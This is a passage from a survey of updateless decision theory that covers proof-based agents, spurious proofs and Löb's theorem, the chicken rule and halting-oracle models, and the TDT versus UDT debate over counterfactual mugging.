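The same search leads to cooperation between identical programs in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose `world()` calls `agent()` once for each suspect and returns minus the number of years the first suspect serves. The result is −1 if `agent()` returns "stay silent" in both calls and −5 if it returns "confess" in both, so the agent stays silent. When the second suspect runs different code, the agent must also prove that the two programs always agree, and the length limit must be high enough to allow that proof.

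Slepnev's agent always stops, because it only checks proofs and there are finitely many below the limit. It never runs `world()` or calls itself, so it avoids the problem one reader raised, that two such agents would simulate each other simulating the world forever. Slepnev suggested that if the agent finds no theorem of the right form, it could return zero or pick an action at random.

### Why the theorem the agent acts on is true

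Since the agent returns 1, the statement "agent() = 2" is false, so the second theorem above has a false premise. In formal logic, "P implies Q" is false only when P is true and Q is false, so an implication with a false premise is always true. "Agent() = 2 implies world() = 1,000,000,000" is therefore as true as the version with 1,000. If the agent found a proof of the billion-dollar version, it would take both boxes and get $1,000. Slepnev had to show that this cannot happen.

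He supposes that the agent returns A because it has proved "`agent() = A` implies `world() = U`", where U is the largest value in any theorem it found. Returning A makes the premise true. If the formal system is sound, the implication is also true, so `world()` returns U.

Consistency is enough for this step. Both programs finish running, so the formal system can prove what each returns by following its code step by step. Suppose `world()` returned V, a number other than U. The system would prove that `agent() = A`, and hence that `world() = U`, but it would also prove that `world() = V`, and a consistent system cannot prove both.

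In Newcomb's problem, the agent is certain to find the theorem that taking one box leads to $1,000,000. It would take both boxes only if it also proved that doing so leads to at least that much. But it would then return 2, which makes `world()` return only 1,000, so the theorem would be false. If the formal system is consistent, the agent therefore never finds such a proof, and it takes one box.

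The argument also explains why the agent's picture of a rejected action looks coherent. Suppose it proved both that action 2 leads to $1,000 and that action 2 leads to $2,000. Since `world()` returns only one number, "agent() = 2" would imply a contradiction. Anything follows from a contradiction, so with a few more lines the agent could prove that action 2 leads to any sum at all, however large. It would then take action 2, the premise would be true, and the formal system would have proved a contradiction outright. In a consistent system, the agent therefore finds at most one result for each action. (The exception is a proof so close to the length limit that there is no room for the extra lines.)

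One reader asked why the agent could not follow this reasoning itself, conclude that it will take one box, and so refute "agent() = 2". It could try in two ways, but both fail. If it traces its own program step by step, the full record is too long to be one of the proofs it examines, because the program examines every proof up to the limit. If it uses the general argument above, it must assume that the formal system is consistent, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency.

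An agent's decision-making would suffer if it knew its own choice too early. Nesov (2010), in *Notion of Preference in Ambient Control*, imagined a consistent agent that has proved it will take action 2 and still has time to search. It can prove that action 1 leads to $100,000, because the premise that it takes action 1 is false. It then takes action 1, which contradicts what it proved. Knowing the outcome is just as harmful. If the agent knows that the outcome is $1,000 and then proves that action 1 leads to $500, it can prove that action 1 leads to both, and therefore to any sum.

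A commenter under Slepnev's post ran into this problem by adding the rule "the agent takes the action with the best consequence" to the agent's axioms. The axioms then prove that the agent takes one box. "The agent takes two boxes" is therefore false, which makes "if the agent takes two boxes, it gets a billion dollars" true. By the same rule, the agent does not take one box, so the axioms are inconsistent. The reply was that the rule for turning theorems into actions has to stay outside the theory. The programmer writes the rule into the agent's code, and the agent follows it without using it as a premise.

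### A meaning for "could"

Slepnev called the result "a workable concept of 'could'". A deterministic program with complete knowledge of itself can return only one answer, yet his agent compares several actions and never discovers that all but one are impossible. The agent treats an action as one it could take if it can prove what the consequences would be. Slepnev hoped that results like this would eventually remove the need for separate theories of counterfactuals based on modal logic, the logic of possibility and necessity.

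In the comments, Benja Fallenstein explained why a more familiar meaning, which Fallenstein called a physical counterfactual, would not work. A physical counterfactual takes the state of the world at the moment of decision, replaces the agent with a version that has decided on X, and applies the laws of physics from there. In a Prisoner's Dilemma between identical copies, this reasoning leads both to defect, as CDT does. To cooperate, the copies must instead consider what would happen if the program they both run returned a different result.

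The reader she was answering said that physical counterfactuals were exactly what people mean by "could". A person who cannot read their own source code can suppose that they do A, and then suppose that they do B, without contradiction. This seems right about everyday speech, which Slepnev never claimed to analyse, but it doesn't help a program that can read its own code and find a copy of itself elsewhere.

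Slepnev acknowledged that his result makes sense only of an agent's counterfactuals about itself. If agent A reasons about agent B in the same way, he wrote, "it will fail miserably". A may be able to prove what B will do, and it could then prove any claim about what would follow if B did something else. The method also gives no meaning to a sentence like "the sky could have been green".

It also needs a world that depends only on what the agent returns. Slepnev called problems with such a world "fair". If `world()` can read the agent's source code or measure how long it runs, it can give any particular agent a low payoff, so no agent does well in every world. Newcomb's problem is fair because the Predictor responds only to the choice. Slepnev thought the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma between separate programs was not fair, because each program has to examine how the other reasons.

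He also called the algorithm completely impractical. With an alphabet of 50 symbols, there are about 10^170 strings of 100 symbols to check, and useful proofs can be much longer. He suggested that a more realistic program might accept proofs from elsewhere instead of searching for them, for instance by reading books on game theory.

This led one commenter to ask how anyone could judge a faster, approximate version. The shortest route through a set of cities is the same whatever method one uses to find it, so one can measure how far an approximate method falls short. But "what would happen if I did X" seemed to have meaning only inside one particular algorithm. Slepnev replied that people outside the world program can still see where the agent is, put different agents there, and compare what `world()` returns.

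### Preference as a definition

Another commenter objected to letting the agent study the source code of `world()`. Many programs compute the same result, and an agent with limited time may be able to prove things about one of them that it cannot prove about another. The commenter argued that what the agent wants should depend on the result, not on how the program is written. Nesov argued instead that what matters is how a program without inputs defines the single number it returns. In Newcomb's problem, that number turns out to be 1,000,000. A program that just returned 1,000,000 would have the same output, but the agent could not influence that output.

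In October 2010 Nesov extended this from programs to definitions of any kind. He used A for the agent's actual action and U for the actual utility, and gave each its own axioms. He called the axioms for U the agent's preference. They can belong to Peano arithmetic, set theory or another first-order theory, and they need not describe a program. If they describe an outcome instead of a utility, that outcome can be a real number, an infinite set or any other mathematical structure. The world they describe need not be deterministic, as long as its properties follow logically from the definition. This gives a more precise meaning to Dai's suggestion that an agent might try to optimise parts of mathematics.

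In this scheme, the agent has to discover its utility function. Nesov defines a utility function as a function F for which the agent can prove that F(A) = U and can prove the particular value of F(X) for each possible action X. In Newcomb's problem, F(1) = 1,000,000 and F(2) = 1,000. The second condition rules out a trivial function that returns U for every action, which would satisfy the first condition but which the agent could not use because it does not know which number U is.

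The agent cannot find two utility functions that disagree. If F(2) were 1,000 and G(2) were 2,000, it could prove that "A = 2" implies two different utilities, which would lead to the contradiction that Slepnev's argument rules out. The agent therefore starts with separate definitions of its action and its utility, works out how utility depends on action, and picks the action with the highest value. It does not need to be given the values of unrealised possibilities, because those values follow from the definition of the one real world.

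Nesov's agent receives no observations. He suggested in the comments that, instead of a single action, it could choose a program that takes observations as input and responds to them, which is much like choosing a policy under UDT1.1. The consistency of the agent's reasoning depends on the point at which it runs out of time and must act. Nesov had not formalised this point, and he listed it first among the open problems. A precise form for preferences does not solve Dai's problem of translating human preferences, because somebody still has to write the axioms.

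### True statements that mislead

An agent in a complicated world can rarely prove exactly how much utility an action leads to. One commenter proposed letting the agent assume any unproved statement X, look for proofs that "X and agent() = A" implies world() = U, and give more weight to results that need a shorter X. Slepnev pointed out that X could be "false", which is very short and implies any utility.

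Another commenter considered an agent that assigns probabilities to statements and maximises expected utility, as Dai had intended. A designer might hope to judge the source of these probabilities by how rarely it gives high probability to something false. The commenter showed that this is not enough, using a world that returns 1,000 if the agent takes action 1 and 5 if it does not. Suppose the agent is 99 per cent confident of two statements:

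- agent() = 1 implies world() = 1
- agent() = 2 implies world() = 5

The agent takes action 2 and gets 5, although action 1 was worth 1,000. Both statements are true. The second describes what happened, and the first has a false premise because the agent did not take action 1. The agent made the bad advice true by following it, so checking for false beliefs would not reveal the mistake.

A reply concluded that a mathematical intuition could be "100% truthful and evil at the same time". Slepnev's agent avoids the trap in this example because it can easily prove that action 1 leads to 1,000, and its formal system, if consistent, cannot also produce a proof that would make the agent choose action 2. Dai's agent lacks this protection unless its intuition meets some standard besides accuracy, and nobody in the discussion could say what that standard was.

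Proofs can also mislead an agent that searches through them less thoroughly than Slepnev's does. In *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, Slepnev, writing as cousin_it (2012), credited Fallenstein with first noticing that UDT agents are vulnerable to "spurious" proofs. These proofs are valid, but their conclusions about an action hold only because the agent does not take it.

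## Spurious proofs and the halting-oracle model

Spurious proofs can arise even in a choice between a $5 note and a $10 note, where there is no predictor, no twin and no coin. The world program is short:

```
def world():
    if agent() == 5:
        return 5
    return 10
```

The 5-and-10 problem can arise when the agent looks for one theorem about each note and stops once it has one. Suppose it proves `agent() = 5 implies world() = 5` for the $5 note. For the $10 note, it should prove `agent() = 10 implies world() = 10`, but the first theorem it finds is `agent() = 10 implies world() = 0`. It compares 5 with 0 and takes the $5. Because `agent() = 10` is now false, the implication about the $10 note is true, and the agent has made no logical mistake.

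Slepnev's 2010 agent would take the $10, because it keeps searching up to its limit and also finds the theorem about getting 10. The problem also depends on the agent being part of the world it reasons about. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the contrasting example of Alexei, who plays a video game and affects it only through the controller. He could not deduce his choice from the game's code, whereas a program that knows its own code may be able to deduce its choice before it acts.

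### Löb's theorem and self-fulfilling proofs

The bad theorem about the $10 note seems to depend on itself. It is true only because the agent refuses the $10, and the agent refuses only because it found the theorem. Löb's theorem shows that such a theorem can be proved despite this circularity.

Löb's theorem applies to Peano arithmetic and to any formal system that includes it. If the system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", then it can prove P. The system can therefore prove this implication only for statements that it can prove anyway, which is surprising, because it seems that a trustworthy system should be able to prove it for every statement. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the special case where P is "0 = 1". "If 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1" amounts to saying that 0 = 1 is not provable, and so that the system is consistent. A system that proved its own consistency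 would therefore prove that 0 = 1.

The proof uses the diagonal lemma, a standard method for writing sentences that refer to themselves, to construct a sentence L that is equivalent to "if L is provable, then P". If L is provable, the system proves "if L is provable, then P". It also proves that L is provable, so it proves P. This argument can be formalized within the system, so the system proves "if L is provable, then P is provable". By assumption, it also proves "if P is provable, then P". Together these give "if L is provable, then P", which is equivalent to L. So L is provable, and therefore P is too.

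Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, applied the theorem to the two notes. The agent in this version tries out possible payoffs for each action in a fixed order and keeps the first one it can prove. Suppose it tries 5 first for the $5 note and 0 first for the $10 note, and Peano arithmetic can prove that it does. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Assume that "the agent takes the $5" is provable.
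2. Then "the agent does not take the $10" is provable, and so is "if the agent takes the $10, it gets 0".
3. The agent tries 0 first for the $10 note, so it finds this theorem and looks no further.
4. It compares 5 with 0 and takes the $5.

Peano arithmetic can carry out these steps, so it proves "if it is provable that the agent takes the $5, then the agent takes the $5". By Löb's theorem, it proves that the agent takes the $5. If Peano arithmetic is sound, the agent does take it.

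The argument needs the fixed order in step 3. Without it, a proof that the $10 note pays 0 might exist, but the agent might find the correct theorem first. If the argument worked for any order, one could swap the notes and also prove that the agent takes the $10, a contradiction.

In March 2012 Slepnev, posting as cousin_it, gave a worked example in which a separate program supplies the proof. The agent checks any proof it receives and, if the proof is valid and shows that some action is best, takes that action. The supplier searches all possible proofs for a proof of the statement X, "taking the $5 leads to 5, and not taking it leads to at most 5". If X is provable, the supplier finds the proof and the agent takes the $5. This makes the first half of X true and gives the second half a false premise, so X is true. The formal system can prove that X is true if X is provable, so by Löb's theorem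 X is provable. The agent therefore receives a valid proof that it should take the smaller note.

Slepnev's example involves a malicious supplier, but he warned that a designer could also build a bad proof searcher by accident. If the world program runs a long calculation before it pays out the $10, the natural proof that the $10 is better has to trace that calculation, so it is longer than a spurious proof that ignores it. A searcher that starts with the actions likely to have short proofs may then find the spurious proof first. If the long calculation ended in a payoff of 0 instead of 10, the same agent might make the right choice because of a spurious proof.

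### The agent with an oracle

Slepnev had published the group's answer on 18 December 2011, in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*. A halting oracle is an imaginary device that correctly answers whether any given program will eventually stop. No computer program can do this for all programs. Slepnev used the oracle only to find out what a formal system S, such as Peano arithmetic, can prove. To check a statement, the agent asks the oracle about a program that searches through all the proofs in S and stops if it finds a proof of that statement. If the oracle answers that the program stops, the statement is provable, and otherwise it has no proof of any length.

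The agent A and the world program U can both call the oracle, and A has the source code of both. It chooses in three steps:

1. For each action *a*, it asks whether S proves A() ≠ *a*. If so, it returns *a* immediately.
2. For each action *a*, it looks for a utility *u* such that S proves "A() = *a* implies U() = *u*". If it finds none for some action, it must "break down and cry because the universe is unfair".
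3. It returns the action with the highest utility found in step 2.

Slepnev called step 1 "playing chicken with the universe", after the game in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. Nesov had formulated this "chicken rule" that April. If S proves that the agent will not take some action, the agent immediately takes it.

In Newcomb's problem, action 1 is taking only box B and action 2 is taking both boxes. Slepnev used two lemmas to show that the agent takes only box B.

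**Lemma 1.** S proves "A() = 1 implies U() = 1,000,000" and "A() = 2 implies U() = 1,000". Both follow from U's source code alone, as they did for the 2010 agent.

**Lemma 2.** If S is sound, it proves no other utility for either action. Suppose it proved "A() = 1 implies U() = 42". By Lemma 1, it also proves that A() = 1 implies U() = 1,000,000. U returns only one number, so S proves A() ≠ 1. The chicken rule then makes the agent return 1, and S has proved something false. The same argument works for action 2. (If S proved that the agent takes neither action, the agent would return whichever it checked first, and S would again have proved something false.)

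A sound S therefore never triggers the chicken rule. The agent finds 1,000,000 for one box and 1,000 for two, and returns 1.

Slepnev first wrote that breaking the prediction would make S inconsistent. He corrected the post after a reader called Misha pointed out that it only makes S unsound. S has proved the false statement A() ≠ 1, but it would be inconsistent only if it also proved A() = 1. Suppose the agent checks action 2 before action 1. To prove that the agent returns 1, S would have to prove that the agent got past action 2, and therefore that S does not prove A() ≠ 2. Since an inconsistent system proves everything, S would then have proved its own consistency, which a consistent S cannot do. This obstacle does not arise for the action the agent checks first, and a commenter showed that a proof that the agent does not take that action would make S inconsistent.

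Another reader thought the argument undermined itself. It proves that A() = 1, and so that A() ≠ 2, but the agent returns 2 if A() ≠ 2 is provable. The reply was that the agent consults only S, so a proof in a stronger system does not trigger the chicken rule. If S is Peano arithmetic, the people analysing the agent can carry out the argument in standard set theory, which can prove that Peano arithmetic is sound.

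The rule also solves the 5-and-10 problem. S proves from the world program that taking the $10 leads to 10. If S also proved that taking the $10 leads to 0, it would prove that the agent does not take the $10, and the agent would immediately take it. Benson-Tilsen's argument fails for the same reason. If S is consistent and proves that the agent takes the $5, then the agent takes the $10, so S can no longer derive "if it is provable that the agent takes the $5, then the agent takes the $5" in this way.

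### Optimality without a length limit

Slepnev noted that absurd claims about the consequences of an action the agent does not take are true and, in a computable world, also provable. This makes it hard to define the "best" action as the one with the best true or provable consequence.

The 2010 agent avoided this by searching only for proofs up to a fixed length. But the programmer has to choose that length, and the world program doesn't determine what it should be. If the limit is too low, the agent misses the proofs it needs. Without a limit, an ordinary program still has to stop searching at some point, and it may stop at a spurious proof. According to a reply under *Rational vs. real utilities in the cousin_it-Nesov model of UDT*, the group began with time limits and introduced the oracle mainly to get rid of them.

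The agent with an oracle takes proofs of every length into account. If S is sound and proves a utility for every action, it proves only one utility for each, and the agent returns the action with the highest utility. Slepnev could therefore define the optimal action as the one S proves to be best, without setting an arbitrary limit on proof length. The agent can in fact take only one action, but S cannot prove which one, because the choice depends on what S can prove. The definition depends on S, so a stronger system may identify a best action in worlds where a weaker one cannot.

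Slepnev hoped that the worlds in which the agent does not break down would roughly match the "fair" problems, in which only the agent's action affects the result, but he admitted that he had no strong argument for this. One reader suggested assigning a utility of 0 to any action without a provable result, so that the agent would always return something. Slepnev agreed that this would work, but he was uncomfortable calling the agent optimal in such worlds, which often arise in games where the players have different payoffs.

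Readers also proposed ways to do without the chicken rule, such as rejecting any implication whose shortest proof works by disproving its premise. Slepnev replied that the workshop list had already considered this. He could defeat it by altering the formal system to make some proofs longer than others, so whether the agent chose well would depend on the exact order of the proofs.

Another reader suggested imagining that the agent acts at random with some tiny probability, so that no action is impossible. This works in Newcomb's problem if the Predictor's copy of the agent makes the same random choices as the agent itself. If their random choices are independent, an agent that normally takes both boxes will find that taking one box by accident nearly always yields an empty box, since the Predictor's copy still took both, and so it will keep taking both. The reply was that linked random choices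 are not realistic in problems like the Prisoner's Dilemma.

### The follow-ups of 2012

In February 2012 Stiennon, writing as Nisan (2012), wrote out the proofs in full in *Formulas of arithmetic that behave like decision agents*. Stiennon replaced the program and its oracle with a formula of Peano arithmetic that refers to itself through the diagonal lemma. The formula has two possible values, "cooperate" and "defect". If Peano arithmetic proves that the formula does not take one of these values, the formula takes that value. Otherwise it cooperates if cooperating provably leads to a higher payoff, and defects if not.

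Stiennon proved that this agent never has to use the chicken rule, as long as Peano arithmetic plus the axiom "Peano arithmetic is consistent" is consistent. Under this assumption, which is weaker than soundness, the agent picks the larger of two payoffs and cooperates with itself in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The formula treats the agent's two options differently, so Stiennon also conjectured, and later proved, that the agent still reaches the better outcome if the options' effects are swapped. Stiennon's first proof of cooperation used Löb's theorem. Slepnev suspected that the theorem was unnecessary, and Stiennon eventually found a proof without it.

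In March 2013 a reader called Karl identified a problem with the chicken rule when two players are the same except for the order in which they check their actions. Peano arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. If it were inconsistent, it would prove everything, and each player would take whichever action it checked first, so one would cooperate and the other would defect. Peano arithmetic therefore cannot prove that the two players always act alike, and the player that checks "cooperate" first cannot prove that cooperating leads to mutual cooperation. The difference in order deprives the players of the proof they need, even though the rule never actually applies to either of them.

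In March, Nesov (2012) showed in *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method* how a program could use the chicken rule without an oracle. He compared the rule to the standard proof that no program can predict whether every other program will halt, in which a program looks up the prediction about itself and does the opposite. Suppose the longest proof the agent needs has length L. In Newcomb's problem, L is known because both proofs use only the world program. The agent first searches all proofs of length up to slightly more than 2L and immediately takes any action that one of them rules out. If it finds no such proof, it then looks for the consequences of each action.

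If there were a spurious proof of length L or less about taking one box, the agent could combine it with the natural proof to get a proof, only a few steps longer than 2L, that it does not take one box. It would find this proof in the first search and take one box, so S would be unsound. If S is sound, the agent therefore finds no spurious proof before it decides. A commenter objected that the length of the first search is part of the agent's code, so increasing it might also increase L. Nesov agreed that this could happen, although it does not in his example. The designer needs an upper bound on L that still holds after the longer search is added.

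Slepnev's model without proof limits, from the same month, does not require anyone to know L in advance. The agent searches until it has one theorem about each action. It then runs a much longer search for a proof that it does not take some action, with the length of this search depending on the proofs it has already found. If it finds such a proof, it takes that action. This catches a spurious proof if the natural proof is short enough for the second search to find.

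In August, Fallenstein proposed a model for agents that cannot prove exactly what each action leads to. She had in mind an AI considering whether to rewrite itself, which will often be unable to prove this. Her agent considers a finite set of "logical worlds", each of which labels every sentence of arithmetic up to some enormous length as true or false. She removed the worlds that contradict a long initial list of theorems and gave the rest equal probability. The agent then calculates the expected utility of each policy, given that it follows it, and chooses the best.

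A conditional probability is undefined when its condition has probability zero, so Fallenstein kept a version of the chicken rule, under which the agent immediately follows any policy that has probability zero. She argued that the program always halts and never has to use the rule. If it followed such a policy, the sentence "the agent follows this policy" would be true. If Peano arithmetic is sound, the list of theorems cannot rule out the world in which every sentence has its correct truth value, so the policy would have a probability above zero, which is a contradiction. Fallenstein was not sure that giving every remaining world equal probability was a good choice. She mainly wanted a concrete example that people could prove things about.

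### Whether an agent needs the chicken rule

Benson-Tilsen thought the rule unsatisfying because the agent seems to sabotage its own self-knowledge. The rule may also not be reflectively consistent, since an agent that could edit its own code might delete the rule. *Two Issues with Playing Chicken with the Universe* describes an agent that pictures the number it is about to choose, so a brain scan can show that it will choose 5. Slepnev's rule applies only to proofs in S, so it does not cover brain scans. If it did, an agent shown that it was about to take the $10 would have to take the $5.

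But Benson-Tilsen also proved that a certain class of simple agents needs something like the rule. These agents have a finite number of actions. They try out possible payoffs for each action in a fixed order, using an oracle to check which payoffs are provable. For each action, such an agent ends up with either the true payoff or the one it tried first. If the payoff it tries first for some action is too low, then in some worlds it never takes that action, however high the true payoff is. The only order that guarantees the best result starts, for every action, with a payoff at least as high as any that could occur.

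This order has the same effect as the chicken rule. If S proved that the agent does not take some action, it would also prove that the action leads to the highest payoff. The agent would then choose an action proved to lead to the highest payoff and, if S is sound, would receive that payoff.

Soares and Fallenstein's *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* describes an algorithm that searches in this way and has no separate chicken rule. It starts with the best outcome and checks whether Peano arithmetic proves that any action leads to it. If not, it moves on to the next best outcome, and it returns the first action for which it finds a proof. Suppose two identical copies of the algorithm play a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3 for exploiting the other player, 2 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for being exploited. The algorithm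 finds no proof that either action leads to 3. It then finds a proof that cooperating leads to 2, so it cooperates.

The algorithm can fail when it evaluates another agent's options. Soares and Fallenstein give the example of an agent that always chooses "Low", although "High" would lead to the best outcome and "Med" to the second best. Peano arithmetic proves that this agent does not choose "Med", and therefore proves that choosing "Med" would lead to the best outcome. If the algorithm checks "Med" before "High", it wrongly identifies "Med" as the best option.

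There are also versions in provability logic, which replaces the details of Peano arithmetic with a symbol □, meaning "it is provable that". In *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality*, the action is a sentence A and the desired outcome is a sentence U. A is true exactly when it is provable that A implies U:

A ↔ □(A → U)

Suppose U is true exactly when A is. Then "A implies U" is trivially provable, so A and U are both true. Now suppose U is true exactly when A is false. "A implies U" then amounts to "not A", so A is true exactly when "not A" is provable. A sound system cannot prove "not A", because the proof would make A true. A is therefore false, and U is true. Both cases give the desired outcome without a separate chicken rule. Provability logic is decidable, so a program can always work out in finite time what such an agent does.

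Agents of this kind can still misjudge the actions they reject, whether the chicken rule is explicit or built into the search. Suppose the $5 note pays 5 and the $10 note pays 10, except that the $10 note pays 0 if S proves that the agent does not take it. A sound S cannot prove this about an agent that does take the $10, so an agent that simply took it would get 10. An agent that follows the chicken rule takes the $5 instead.

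To see why, let C be the statement "if the agent takes the $10, then S proves that it does not". If S proves C, it also proves that taking the $10 leads to 0. The agent would then prefer the $5 and would take the $10 only if the chicken rule forced it to, which happens only if S proves that it does not take the $10. C would therefore be true. This reasoning can be carried out in S, so S proves "if C is provable, then C is true", and by Löb's theorem it proves C. The agent therefore concludes that the $10 note is worth nothing. This world is arguably unfair in Slepnev's sense, because the payoff depends on what S can prove about the agent as well as on what the agent does. But the agent was supposed to break down in an unfair world, and here it does not, because S proves exactly one payoff for each note.

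## Whether to update on what has been observed

Slepnev's proof-searching agents receive no observations, so they have nothing to update on. For agents that do receive observations, TDT and UDT differ on whether to update. A TDT agent first discards the possible worlds that its observations rule out, then looks for the best action in those that remain. A UDT agent keeps all the worlds at their original weights. In counterfactual mugging, where Omega asks for $100 after the agent has lost a coin toss, the TDT agent keeps its money and the UDT agent pays.

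Yudkowsky saw the difficulty before Dai had posted his theory. In his July 2009 list of unsolved problems, he raised the stakes to $1,000 against $1,000,000, which makes being a payer worth $499,500 on average before the toss. He thought that paying was the only reflectively consistent answer, meaning that an agent that expected many such offers would rewrite itself to pay. But he had no general theory that implied it. By the time Omega asks, he wrote, "I already know I'm not going to get the million". He wanted a formal rule for deciding as if he did not know how the coin had landed, and for acting on that decision even though he knew.

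### What a TDT agent holds fixed

In *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* (2009), Yudkowsky gives the value of an action *a* as

Σ U(*o*) P(this computation returns *a* □→ *o* | rest of the universe),

where *o* runs over the outcomes and □→ means "if this were so, that would follow". The agent evaluates this on a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects, with an extra node for the output of its own computation. It sets that node to *a* and recalculates everything downstream of it. Everything else stays as the agent has observed it to be.

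Some things that depend on a decision may already have happened. In Parfit's Hitchhiker, a driver finds someone dying of thirst in the desert and will take them to town only if the driver expects to get $100 on arrival. Both people are entirely selfish, and the driver is very good at reading faces. Someone who follows CDT or EDT would have no reason to pay once in town, so the driver leaves them to die. A TDT agent pays even though it is already safe. The driver's prediction depends on the output of the agent's computation, so the agent recalculates the prediction and concludes that if it had decided not to pay, it would still be in the desert.

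A TDT agent will therefore set aside an observation, but only if what it observed depends on its decision. Omega's coin flip doesn't depend on the decision, so the coin stays at tails in the agent's calculation. When the coin is tails, Omega's prediction doesn't affect the money, so the agent would lose $100 by paying and nothing by refusing.

Yudkowsky called the updateless theory "even stranger" than his own. As far as he could tell, a UDT agent ignores every fact except which inputs its computation has received. It also counts copies of itself that Omega merely imagines, including copies in worlds that are logically impossible, such as one where the third decimal digit of pi is 3. (It is 1.)

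Because Yudkowsky had published so little of TDT, readers were unsure what it recommended. The reader who asked *Does TDT pay in Counterfactual Mugging?* (2010) had seen an old article that said it did not, and was puzzled that nobody used this as a decisive argument for UDT. One reply was that people did consider it a pretty good argument. Another was that TDT was underspecified, and that Nesov thought one could set it up by hand so that the agent paid, by drawing a graph that includes the heads world as something the agent still cares about. This does little to defend TDT, because whoever draws the graph must already know that the agent should pay.

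In October 2012 Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, tried to find out exactly where TDT goes wrong by drawing the problem as a Bayes net, a graph that shows which variables depend on which. After he removed the nodes that only passed on their inputs, two nodes fed into the money: the coin and the agent's decision algorithm. He used Yudkowsky's stakes:

| | Algorithm says "give $1,000 on tails" | Algorithm says "refuse" |
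|---|---|---|
| Coin lands heads | +$1,000,000 | $0 |
| Coin lands tails | −$1,000 | $0 |

While the coin node is uncertain, giving is better. Once Omega announces tails, the top row disappears and refusing is better. Armstrong found nothing in the second graph to suggest that refusing was a mistake. He concluded that the problem was updating itself, and that the graphs could not express this because they could not represent the agent's own knowledge of the graph. He amended the post after a commenter corrected his account of how TDT treats the causes of the decision algorithm, but the correction did not affect what happens to the coin.

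Armstrong also noticed that the answer may depend on how Omega makes its prediction. Suppose that when the coin lands heads, Omega runs a simulation of the agent and tells it "tails" to see what it does. An agent that hears "tails" then cannot be sure the coin landed tails, because it may be the simulation. If it thinks the two cases are equally likely and cares about the real agent's money, then with Nesov's original stakes, paying is worth $4,950 on average, just as it was before the toss. The agent reaches this figure by updating in the ordinary way. But the argument requires Omega to lie to its simulations, and it fails if Omega predicts by some other method, such as proving a theorem about the agent's code.

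### Nesov's charge against TDT

Yudkowsky had argued for TDT partly by claiming that other agents would want to adopt it. He writes in his manuscript's abstract that a causal or evidential agent would choose to imitate a timeless one on many problems if it could, and he argues for this from cases like Newcomb's problem. In an August 2009 comment, Nesov applied the same test to TDT. He wrote "I don't want to become a TDT agent" and explained that TDT agents are not reflectively consistent either. A TDT agent that expected to meet Omega would rewrite itself to be more like a UDT agent, and Nesov called this "the same argument as with CDT self-modifying into a TDT".

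The argument relies on the claim that any agent would accept Omega's bargain if asked beforehand. This is true, but how early the agent must be asked depends on its decision theory. Suppose Omega scans the agent, tosses the coin, and then reveals the result. A CDT agent will commit to paying only before the scan, while its commitment can still affect what Omega finds. After the scan, it regards the prediction as settled and refuses. An EDT agent will commit at any time until it learns the result, since its choice remains good evidence about the prediction. The same should hold for a TDT agent, because its computation determines the prediction regardless of when the scan took place. After the reveal, none of them sees a reason to pay.

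Nesov did not think his remedy was very original. He had been recommending it for months and had designed counterfactual mugging to show where it mattered. He described it as ordinary expected-utility maximisation, used to choose a whole strategy, or the agent's source code, instead of each decision separately.

Yudkowsky conceded in a comment to Dai that Dai might have solved one of the open problems on the July list. He repeated the concession on 19 August in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009), where he estimated that a properly constructed TDT would solve 95 per cent of the Newcomb-like problems he had seen in the literature and added that Nesov and Dai "may have solved" one of the rest. He was cautious because of what updateless decision theory implied about evidence, as in his example of the red and green rooms.

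### Paying after the coin has landed

Nesov's criticism concerns what an agent would want to become before it meets Omega. It does not follow that someone who has never made a commitment and already knows the coin came up tails should hand over the money. A participant in a later forum discussion said that future muggings were not a difficult problem, and that paying in the one "in front of you" was the hardest to justify.

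A commenter under Armstrong's post took this position. The commenter was willing to commit in advance to every bet with a positive expected payoff, "except for unannounced setups where I am told that I have already lost". When somebody asked about setups in which a person who would have said yes had a good chance of winning a fortune, the commenter asked for a realistic example. Someone who holds this position loses money on average to anybody who runs Omega's game without notice, but can reply that nobody runs it that way.

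Higher stakes make the updateless answer harder to accept. Another reader asked whether the same answer held if the agent had to destroy itself instead of paying $100, and the reward on the other side of the coin was 100 copies of the agent, created too far away for it ever to interact with them. The reply was that the case was the same in principle, and that not updating is "strictly superior" because an agent that does not update can make choices that are not open to one that does. On this view, whether human beings have any preferences about worlds that did not come about was a separate question, though it is much of what is at issue for a person facing Omega.

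Academic philosophers can answer, as causal theorists do in Newcomb's problem, that being irrational is sometimes an advantage. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz illustrates this in *On Functional Decision Theory* with a man who is being blackmailed over a secret. If the man refuses to pay and exposes the blackmailer, his secret comes out too and both of them suffer, so he does better to pay. The blackmailer makes the threat because he knows this, and would never threaten a man known to be irrational enough to refuse. On the standard view, it would be better to be that sort of man, but refusing is still irrational once the threat has arrived. Someone who accepts this will say the same about paying Omega after losing the coin toss. Defenders of UDT reject the distinction between a rational choice and the choice of an agent that does well. Counterfactual mugging cannot settle the dispute, because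 both sides agree on the payoffs.

### Is UDT vacuous?

Nesov raised another objection to the updateless approach in the same comment as his charge against TDT. He used the name UDT to mean simply choosing a whole strategy, which made it "a rather vacuous statement". He wrote that it "only achieves reflective consistency pretty much by definition". An agent that already does whatever it would have committed itself to do has nothing left to commit to. He also objected that UDT gives little guidance on what the agent should prefer or how it should find the best strategy.

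Yudkowsky answered that Dai's version had more content than this, because the agent can work out the right action when it needs it, without first returning to a privileged moment to choose a strategy for all time. Nesov agreed that the decisions were local, but thought this made the problem harder. Each local computation has to find its part of the best overall strategy given what the others will do. If one makes a mistake, the others have to detect it and choose the best strategy still possible. He concluded that it no longer mattered whether the computations belonged to one agent, so a full account would also have to explain cooperation between different agents.

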